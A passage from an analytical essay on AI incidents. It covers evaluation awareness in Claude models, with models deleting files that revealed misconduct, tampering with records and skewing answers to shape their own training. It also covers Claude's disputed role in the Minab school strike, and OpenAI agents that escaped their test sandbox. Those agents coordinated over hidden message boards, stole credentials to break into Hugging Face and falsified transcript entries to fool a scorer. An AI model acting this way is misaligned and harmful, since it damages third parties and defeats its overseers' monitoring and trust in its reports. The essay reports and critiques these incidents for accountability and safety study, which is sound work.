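In the test with varied temptations, subtracting ten random directions of comparable strength produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not alone explain the increase in misbehaviour. If the results are taken at face value, suppression undid about three quarters of the improvement over Sonnet 4 in that test, but only a small part of the improvement in research sabotage.

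Neither fraction is precise. The highest figure comes from the most damaging of many directions, and most of the others produced rates between 0 and 5 per cent. But suppression may have left some awareness in place. In an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, almost every direction completely stopped the model from mentioning tests, and misbehaviour sometimes rose above Sonnet 4's level.

Unspoken awareness of being tested may also affect a model's behavior. In one scenario, the model could delete files that revealed its own misconduct. It normally refused, without mentioning a test, but when researchers suppressed one direction in its activations, it deleted them. Anthropic points out that the altered model did not reason about the deletion, so the intervention may have damaged its reasoning instead of revealing how it would behave outside a test.

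Anthropic's experiments on Sonnet 4.5 did not include the blackmail scenario, but its later, similar experiments on Opus 4.5 did. The Opus 4.5 system card reports that blackmail rose slightly when researchers suppressed some of the directions related to awareness of being tested, but not when they suppressed random directions. Rates of research sabotage and of framing people for crimes did not change. Recognising the test therefore seems to explain a small part of Opus 4.5's good behaviour in the blackmail scenario.

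Another finding in the same document complicates Anthropic's account of the failure. In the blackmail test, one of the internal signals that grew most during Opus 4.5's later training was linked to "narrative storytelling prose", while a signal linked to refusing harmful instructions weakened. Anthropic thinks the model may have started treating such scenarios as low-stakes fiction. If so, its explanations of the bad behaviour and of some of the good behaviour both involve the model mistaking the test for a story.

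### Anthropic's reply, and what remains uncertain

Anthropic accepts that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, but argues that the model had also really improved. The final version did at least as well as Sonnet 4 in all the experiments that suppressed this awareness, and usually better. Staff who used early versions for ordinary work saw no sharp difference between the model's behaviour there and in the tests. Many of the scenarios that made the model suspect a test would have seemed odd to a human reader, and it also behaved well in more ordinary scenarios that did not make it suspicious.

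The company adds that test awareness need not involve deception, because noticing a test might simply remind a model of its principles. That is a fair point about motive, but the practical problem remains, since a model that believed a situation was real would not get that reminder. Thezvi, an outside commentator, also doubted in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness was the main reason for the better scores, since the model had improved even in situations it could not have told apart from real use.

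Training on similar scenarios may have taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests. Anthropic suspected this and removed such scenarios from Opus 4.5's training. The UK institute then found that an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but the rate had risen to a similar level by the end of training. Anthropic now suspects the training that teaches Claude to think about why a user is asking something. If so, the training in careful reasoning that seems to improve Claude's behaviour may also make its test scores harder to trust.

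Counting how often a model mentions a test is also an unreliable measure of awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings outsiders can examine. In each model, a simple measurement of internal activity distinguished test questions from real users' messages better than chance, but at least 93.9 per cent of the responses gave no sign of awareness. The internal measurement barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The measurement was fairly crude, which could explain some of the mismatch. The study did not examine whether awareness changed how often models misbehaved.

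In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. The company no longer treats the blackmail test and related tests as its main evidence about this kind of risk.

New scenarios offer another check, because developers can't have trained a model on scenarios written after its training. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested recent models in several. In one, a company founder asked an AI agent to help hide a suspicious payment from investors. Claude Opus 4.6 tampered with company records in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.8 in 1, and DeepSeek V4 in all 20.

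In another experiment, Claude models had to judge whether a second AI had obeyed its instructions. The second AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was no. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6 per cent of the time when told that the correct answer would be used to train future models not to refuse, but only 16.7 per cent of the time when told that the opposite answer would be used this way. Only the stated consequence changed, so the experiment gives unusually clear evidence that the model's expectations about training affected its answers. A stricter definition of obedience cut the wrong answers to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model declined to answer.

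Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, often using Claude models, so these rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour or a fair ranking of companies. But they show that models released after the blackmail had stopped could still falsify records and give answers they had reason to know were wrong. Kutasov and colleagues describe Opus 4.5's zero as a result on their current tests and say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations those tests don't cover.

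## The bombing of a school in Minab: whether AI was to blame

A missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Within days, some people were blaming Claude, which the US military was using in its war against Iran. Later reports pointed to an outdated intelligence record and to commanders who approved targets without having the record checked. Nobody can test these explanations by rerunning the strike and changing one factor at a time, as Anthropic could do hundreds of times with its blackmail test. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not published its own findings.

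### What happened

The strike came on the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign. The school stood in the same walled compound as a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian paramilitary force, and its building had once belonged to the base. According to CNN, as relayed by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, satellite images show that the school and the base shared one site in 2013. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows what look like people playing in the schoolyard.

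The Associated Press (AP, 2026) reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. After bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when several munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound. AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the bombing. However, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's July report for CNN, says that the military completed two stages of damage assessment within a week and that these indicated the United States was responsible.

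### How many people died

Counts of the dead differ. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites the Iranian authorities' early figure of at least 175, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis from November, gives 156. Michigan Public (2026), an American radio network, gave a figure between the two in March.

| Deaths | Origin of the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
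| At least 108 | Hospital doctors on the day, who expected more | AP |
| 156, including 120 children | Not stated | O'Connor |
| 157 to 168 | Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | AP |
| At least 165 | American press reports in March | Michigan Public |
| 168 | Iranian state media | AP |
| At least 175 | Iranian authorities | Human Rights Watch |
| 182 (168 children and 14 adults) | Iranian state media | Cohen |
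| Nearly 200 | Not stated | Xinhua |

Airwars has the best-documented count because it worked from names. It identified 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 members of the school's staff. The figure of 168 children is therefore probably the total number of deaths, misreported as the number of children. Iranian officials have used 168 heavily in propaganda, which is a reason to check it, but Airwars accepts it as the top of its range.

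### The claim that Iran hit the school

President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to a March report carried by the American television station KTNV. In late June he told reporters "I don't think it was us" because, he said, there had been "missiles flying all over the place".

A stray Iranian missile would not explain why at least five buildings in one compound were hit. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report carried by KSL, found that precision missiles appeared to have struck several buildings at the base. Iran's state broadcaster also published photographs of fragments that looked like parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. CNN could not confirm where in the area the fragments had come from, so they are weaker evidence than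 the pattern of damage. An American official told AP that the US military knew from the start that it had carried out strikes nearby.

By mid-July, Trump had accepted that an American mistake was "possible", but he suggested without evidence that pictures of the missile fragments could be "AI generated".

### The claim that AI chose the target

Hours before the strikes on Iran, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude for purposes that included "target identification". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, connects the speculation about Claude to the dispute with Anthropic. It also points out that American forces had made similar mistakes before,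 killing at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in Afghanistan in 2021.

Those cases show that such mistakes can happen without Claude, but they can't show whether Claude contributed to this one, just as outages caused by people couldn't show whether Kiro had contributed to Amazon's.

Claude was one component of the Maven Smart System, which military staff use to plan strikes. Maven, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. It can also suggest targets, help staff rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions for an attack. According to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), planning that used to take hours or days now takes minutes of clicking and dragging. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that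 Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. In the first 24 hours of the war, American and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

Reports disagree about Claude's role in Maven. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. Futurism, a technology news site, relays a New York Times report that Claude helps to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number of targets the two countries struck, so the figure may misreport targets struck with Maven's help as targets Claude suggested. A source close to Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in distancing Claude from target selection, told Channel 4 News for *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military used Claude extensively but that Claude did not draw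 up target lists.

None of these accounts shows whether Claude handled the file on the Minab compound. Maven's logs probably would, but nobody has published them.

The AI Incident Database has nevertheless filed the strike as Incident 1492. Its editors call Claude and Maven "alleged" implicated systems, but an automatic classifier entered "AI" as the main cause, as it did for the Amazon outage. Yet one of the two articles filed under the incident is headlined with the claim that the truth is "far more worrying" than the story that blamed AI.

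### The outdated record

On 11 March, the New York Times reported the military's preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had created the strike coordinates from outdated data, which still marked the school as part of the base. The data came from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Washington Post (2026) interviewed more than a dozen anonymous sources and also reported that an error in the target list was probably the cause.

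The military was still examining whether AI models or other software were to blame. But officials told the New York Times that the bombing was ultimately "human error" whatever the investigation found, according to Futurism. If no finding about the software could change that verdict, it is a judgement about who should take responsibility and is little evidence of what caused the strike.

Reports in July explained why the error had not been corrected. An American official told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who prepared targets never learned of it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes this to a missed note and to computer systems that did not exchange information.

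CNN's report of 7 July, which cited three anonymous sources, added that people had received warnings from two military databases that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, and analysts had time to update only the most urgent ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Some of the remaining records were ten years out of date. Senior commanders approved the targets anyway, for what the sources called "expediency".

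This account moves much of the responsibility from analysts to commanders. If its sources work in intelligence, they have a reason to prefer it. But AP separately reported that an analyst had identified the school. That supports part of the account, because it shows that the correct information existed somewhere in the system.

The warnings also affect how much blame people deserve. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, an officer who believed the record was current would have a low degree of blame, and a commander who knew it was out of date would have a higher one. The laws of war set a separate standard. Human Rights Watch notes that they require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

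### What would have prevented the strike

Up-to-date data would almost certainly have kept American forces from targeting the school. Military experts told Albergotti that Central Command would have removed the building from its target list if anyone had identified it there as a school. American forces could still have bombed the base next door, and the blasts might have hurt children at the school.

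A slower review would probably have prevented the strike too, if reviewers had used the extra time to compare new satellite images with old ones. The fence, the separate entrance and the people in the yard were visible. Without that comparison, Albergotti writes, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the record. Time alone was not enough, since the record had stayed wrong for about ten years without such a rush. The warnings therefore matter more than the pace. If commanders had acted on them, someone would have had to check the compound or leave it off the first day's list.

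It is less certain whether the school would have been bombed without the software, because that depends on what would have replaced Maven. The base was a fixed target, probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and officers could have attacked it using older tools. If leaders had still demanded a thousand targets in a day, staff with slower tools might have skipped even more checks. But the staff might have prepared a shorter list, and a low-priority base with an old record could easily have been left off it. Deciding between these possibilities would require knowing when the compound was added to the first day's plan and whether Maven had ranked it.

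Redesigning the software would more plausibly have prevented the strike than removing it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the alerts as part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, but does not identify that platform as Maven. Commanders could evidently proceed without resolving the alerts. Software that blocked an outdated target until an analyst had rechecked it would have stopped this strike, unless commanders had found a way around that too.

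Several of these factors could each have been necessary for the bombing, so "human or AI" may be a false choice here, as it was for Amazon's outage.

### Whether AI would have noticed the school

Albergotti's sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and they blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. The later reports largely support the sources' account of where the bad record came from. But Albergotti adds, without attributing the claim, that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

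This argument has some merit. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and a program can search far more listings than an analyst can. According to Albergotti, reviewers who notice an anomaly normally request a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

Nobody has tested the claim that a machine would have done better. The military already had AI software for analysing images, and it did not prevent the strike. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and spotting a vehicle is a different task from noticing that part of a base has become a school, but they still give little reason for confidence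 in the claim.

Hindsight also makes the search look easier than it was. Anyone who knows about the school in Minab can find it in a listing, but a reviewer in February had to find it among thousands of records. A fair test would give a model the files as they stood before the strike, including some for sites that had changed use and many for sites that had not. It would count false alarms as well as missed schools, because officers who see too many warnings may start to ignore them.

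If a model passed, that would show that the military had left out a useful check, but the software actually in use could still be to blame.

### Whether faster software shares the cause

Kevin Baker, in a Guardian essay reposted by Palestina Komitee, argues that the fuss about a chatbot drew attention away from a targeting process built for speed. While people debated Claude, Baker writes, "Nobody was arguing about Maven." Yet in 2018 Maven had been the most disputed project in Silicon Valley. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on it, and Google gave up the contract. Palantir then took over and built Maven into a system that takes a target from first detection to the order to strike.

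Baker's "nobody" is too strong. By the end of March, the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part, according to Democracy Now!, an American news programme. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress had also asked about the use of AI in the strikes. But Baker is right that the two questions differ. Even if Claude did not choose the school, Maven could still have helped people to approve it too quickly.

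CNN's July report supports Baker's view that speed was important. It is less clear that the software caused the speed, since CNN's sources described pressure from Pentagon leaders. Fast software may have made the leaders' demands seem achievable, which would make it a partial cause, but that is a guess about what they were thinking.

Two former government advisers make a more general case to O'Connor. Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says that operators have very little time to check that each target is legitimate, so there will be mistakes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, says that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. The arithmetic behind their concern is simple:

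$$\text{expected mistaken strikes} = \text{targets struck} \times \text{chance of a mistake per target}$$

Suppose that one approved target in 1,000 is a civilian building. An army that strikes 100 targets a day should expect one such mistake every ten days, and one that strikes 1,000 should expect one a day. Software that lets an army strike more targets can therefore increase the number of deaths even if the error rate stays the same. If hurried reviewers also miss twice as many errors, the second army should expect two mistakes a day.

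This is a good argument about policy, but it does not establish what caused the strike on Minab. If a faster pace is expected to produce more mistakes, speed is more likely to have contributed to any particular mistake, but some of the mistakes would have happened at the slower pace too.

Feldstein and Lewis also don't blame AI alone. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that protect civilians, and so don't get them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon office that was updating its lists of protected sites, including schools. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told AP that officials already knew the lists were out of date. Bryant has reason to defend the office's work, but the cuts are another plausible cause if an updated list would have included the school.

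### The unpublished investigation

Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results of operations that involve AI. According to Cohen, DIA analysts would normally have carried out a third stage of damage assessment after Minab, reviewing all the relevant images and intelligence, but by early July nobody had asked them to. Cohen's sources believed that leaders were trying to limit the damage, after a DIA assessment a year earlier had angered them by contradicting Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official said instead that an independent investigation had replaced the assessment and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources disputed this.

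A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept the report for further examination because, the official said, the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The command also restricted access to the interviews with those involved, although commanders who were still bombing Iran could have learned from them. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the 2021 strike in Kabul and explain what had happened.

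Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report, which had been almost finished for months, until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

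The Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November, when O'Connor summarised what the press had learned. In that summary, O'Connor attributes the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI", but does not specify which system people relied on too much, or at what stage. Albergotti's claim in March that the early speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong" now looks premature.

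## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face: rival accounts of the cause

OpenAI disclosed far more about the break-in its AI agents carried out in July 2026 than the Pentagon did about Minab. About five weeks after admitting its part, OpenAI published a technical report. It also let outside researchers read more than a thousand transcripts. People still disagree about the cause. The evidence supports several explanations, and the outside researchers had to agree with OpenAI beforehand on which questions they would answer.

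### From unknown intruder to "rogue AI"

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. It did not yet know who was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible. In a post that Common Dreams quoted, the company said it had been testing the models on a benchmark of hacking ability, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

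OpenAI had learned this almost by accident, as *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out, drawing on a talk the company gave in August. An alert on 19 July led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they found that it had already done so while dealing with its own intruder.

The press quickly settled on a motive. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* said the models "escaped containment to try to cheat on a test". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) also described an escape, and Fortune (2026) wrote of "rogue models". Some security specialists objected early on. Tom's Hardware reported that Jake Williams, a cybersecurity veteran, considered the incident a control failure because the sandbox (the sealed-off test environment) had not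 fully contained the model.

The early accounts also got the number of agents wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* attributed more than 17,600 hacking actions to two agents. There were two models, but a developer can run many agents on one model, each with its own task. A month later, the same newspaper reported about 700 attackers "instead of one or two" in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

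Both companies revised their statements. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an edit, apparently by Hugging Face, replaced firm wording about an "answer key" with a more cautious remark about apparent connections. Dubach argues that such corrections are healthy if they are dated.

The main evidence came out on 26 August. OpenAI published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a reconstruction by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

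### The test and the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can break into software through a particular weakness. To prove it has broken in, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that it should be able to get only by breaking in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone and without internet access.

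Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. They divided up the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others. Agents also found ways onto the internet, and on 10 July one came across login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed there.

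About 700 agents joined the attack that followed. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected internal credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but its defenders deserve only part of the credit for ending the attack. A large share of the agents had already stopped running early on 12 July, including all eleven that the METR analysis classed as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down, but could not determine what.

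### Answers or scoring rules

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal the answers. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended weakness. Their instructions contained the same warning. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, which is why they wanted to know how it worked.

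Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
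| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason, the classifier selected the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely. The two reasons also overlap, because a record of someone else's attempt might contain a solution or a clue to the scoring.

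OpenAI gives the other motive more weight, calling attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. But OpenAI also acknowledges in its summary that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. Agents that only wanted the answer should have stopped at that point, so worry about the scorer better explains why they continued. This favours METR's account, although some agents may still have hoped to find a legitimate way of solving their task. A day after the reports came out, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) still gave the older explanation, describing the attack as an attempt "to obtain the answers".

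The agents feared a scoring check that OpenAI had never switched on, so any agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed. For many agents, then, the false belief about the scorer passes the but-for test. But correcting that belief would have led the agents to submit their flags, and unless somebody noticed, OpenAI would have credited its models with break-ins that never happened.

### Tasks that no agent could solve

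Most of the agents that went looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were impossible, because the specified weakness did not actually let anyone in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the software in the benchmark. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

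$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Part of this difference may arise because an agent stops when it solves its task, while one with an impossible task keeps going and has longer to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. But impossible tasks were still a cause if they led to harm by keeping agents working for days.

An unsolved task was not enough on its own to make an agent use the main board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 used the main board.

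### False entries in the transcripts

In the AWS case, a transcript could have settled most of the open questions. Here the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, but they first had to check whether the agents had altered them. At least 96, or roughly 7 per cent, contained false entries, in which the recorded command differed from the one the computer had run.

All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials of the technique. The agents' reasoning, which the transcripts preserved, suggests that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer and gave little thought to human readers. They discussed these plans openly there. The researchers could not rule out better-hidden changes, but they argue that agents capable of making them would probably have left some half-successful attempts behind. This argument is reasonable, although their classifier missed some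 tampering they already knew about.

OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict this finding. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", yet METR found altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate record, but neither report explains whether they do.

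Another difficulty is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had lied.

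### Misaligned models

Unclear instructions explain little of the break-in, though they explained much of Gemini's resistance to shutdown. The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

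A few agents refused, and others hesitated but then gave in. One of those that gave in had written that it should not cause unauthorised harm. According to OpenAI, another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated the message as permission.

These figures support the claim that the models were misaligned, but they don't show how common the misalignment was. The 90 per cent figure comes from agents that were already breaking the rules by using the board, and METR studied no transcripts from the many thousands that never used it. The research model's 95 per cent share also doesn't prove that it was more prone to attack than Sol, because OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model.

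OpenAI describes much of the behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. That description doesn't fit every agent, because some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help others. Many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose, since they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One that still had a very large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

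### Training that rewarded persistence

OpenAI trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. It later reviewed the records of one training run and found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task and had sometimes earned a reward for doing so. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during the run, although the overall rate hardly changed. An earlier message board existed during part of this training, so the model may have learned from using it.

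This explains the misbehaviour better than a general appeal to misalignment, but the evidence is a correlation from a single run. OpenAI searched the records with monitors it had improved using what it knew about the incident. It used the same monitors on the early and late records, so the improvement alone would not produce a rise, but it could exaggerate one if the later behaviour looked more like the attack. OpenAI claims only that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed".

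An ablation would be more convincing. Researchers could train a copy of the model without rewarding those cases, then give it the same impossible tasks, much as Anthropic trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different data.

### Missing safeguards

OpenAI ran the tests without several protections that it gives to customers. It reports that its standard customer set-up can cut the rate at which a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If that holds for the research model, the test set-up was a major cause, since the same model would have attacked far less often under different instructions and controls. But OpenAI does not say which model it used to get this figure, and it calls such experiments preliminary in its technical report.

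OpenAI also calculates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert prevents an attack only if somebody acts on it, and two weeks before the breach, staff had received an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and allowed the evaluation to continue.

### Sixty-four days of warnings

That decision is central to the case against OpenAI's management. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues make the fullest version of that case in a report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which they summarise in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026). They used OpenAI's own disclosures to build a 64-day timeline.

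| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Let the runs continue |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious scanning, which staff traced to ExploitGym | Advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Staff found that an intruder had taken administrator control of the shared service | Rebuilt the service and closed the known route in |
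| 7 July | The rebuilt service was ready | Resumed the evaluations |
| 10–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the connection with Hugging Face | Began stopping ExploitGym |
| 23–29 July | The investigation continued | Shut down the research models, the last on 29 July |

The total of 64 days includes 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Those days can't have caused the attack, though they do show how slowly OpenAI shut its models down. The company had 46 days between the first warning and the break-in on 11 July.

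Nguyen and colleagues also wrongly associate METR's figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages with the alert of 27 June. METR counted them in July, on a board that agents set up only after the restart. The mistake makes the June alert look much more alarming than anything the staff on duty are known to have seen.

The decision to resume on 7 July is the strongest part of the case. It passes the but-for test, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the evaluations that OpenAI then started. Criticising it also relies little on hindsight, because OpenAI already knew that its test environment had led to an administrator-level compromise of one of its own systems. The repairs closed the route OpenAI knew about, but agents reached the internet again by another route the next day.

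In its defence, OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes how this could happen. A researcher reading a transcript sees odd model behaviour, a security tool registers network activity, and an engineer sees a faulty service. The people responding to each sign have a reason to treat it as a problem in their own field and fix only that. Singh compares the restart to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which repeated decisions that a fault was manageable became grounds for accepting it again.

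This helps explain the restart but does not fully excuse it. Security staff had identified the message board on 27 June, so the right people in the company knew about it.

OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much fault to accept. It conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day. The second wording goes beyond admitting a cause and comes close to admitting blame.

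After the August reports, more of the coverage adopted this explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the missed warnings in its headline, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) went further by attributing the breach itself to the response. The IANS headline is too narrow, because a better response would have interrupted the attack, but the poor response doesn't explain why agents kept trying to get out.

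### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these explanations are compatible. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass, and training had probably made them more willing to break rules to find one. The missing safeguards and the restart gave them the opportunity. Changing any one of these might have prevented the attack. OpenAI's plan for avoiding another covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, so it doesn't indicate which cause mattered most.

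The accounts conflict over whether the incident was a freak event. OpenAI calls it "an outlier scenario" that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But the same report describes message boards from May onwards, rewards for out-of-bounds probing and a takeover of the shared service in June. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Most of the contributing factors were therefore not rare, though their combination may have been.

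The accounts also disagree about whether OpenAI lost control. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents "could not be controlled", while OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot about a possible loss of control. The answer depends largely on what control means. OpenAI was able to shut the models down once it decided to, which supports Nguyen and colleagues' view. But it did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into another company, so it could not respond by shutting them down during that time.

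### The dispute over the word "rogue"

The headline in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still used the word "rogue" on the day of the August reports. Singh objects that calling the agents "rogue" presents their autonomy as the cause of the breach and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. Nguyen and colleagues add that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it". They prefer the term "AI model hazards", which classes the incident as an ordinary failure of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

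The word wrongly suggests that responsibility ended when the agents disobeyed. A company that loosens its safeguards and restarts a test after a break-in remains responsible for the result, just as Amazon remained responsible for the permissions it gave Kiro.

But Nguyen and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they describe model outputs as "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". No human decided to attack Hugging Face. Agents with similar tasks on the same board made different choices, and a few withdrew. Making the next model behave better requires finding out why, and a list of management decisions won't explain it. Accounts of the agents' behaviour and of the company's decisions can both be true without excusing either the agents or the company.

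### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI set the period that METR and Redwood could study, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning in May. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- how they worked together
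- whether the nature of the test contributed

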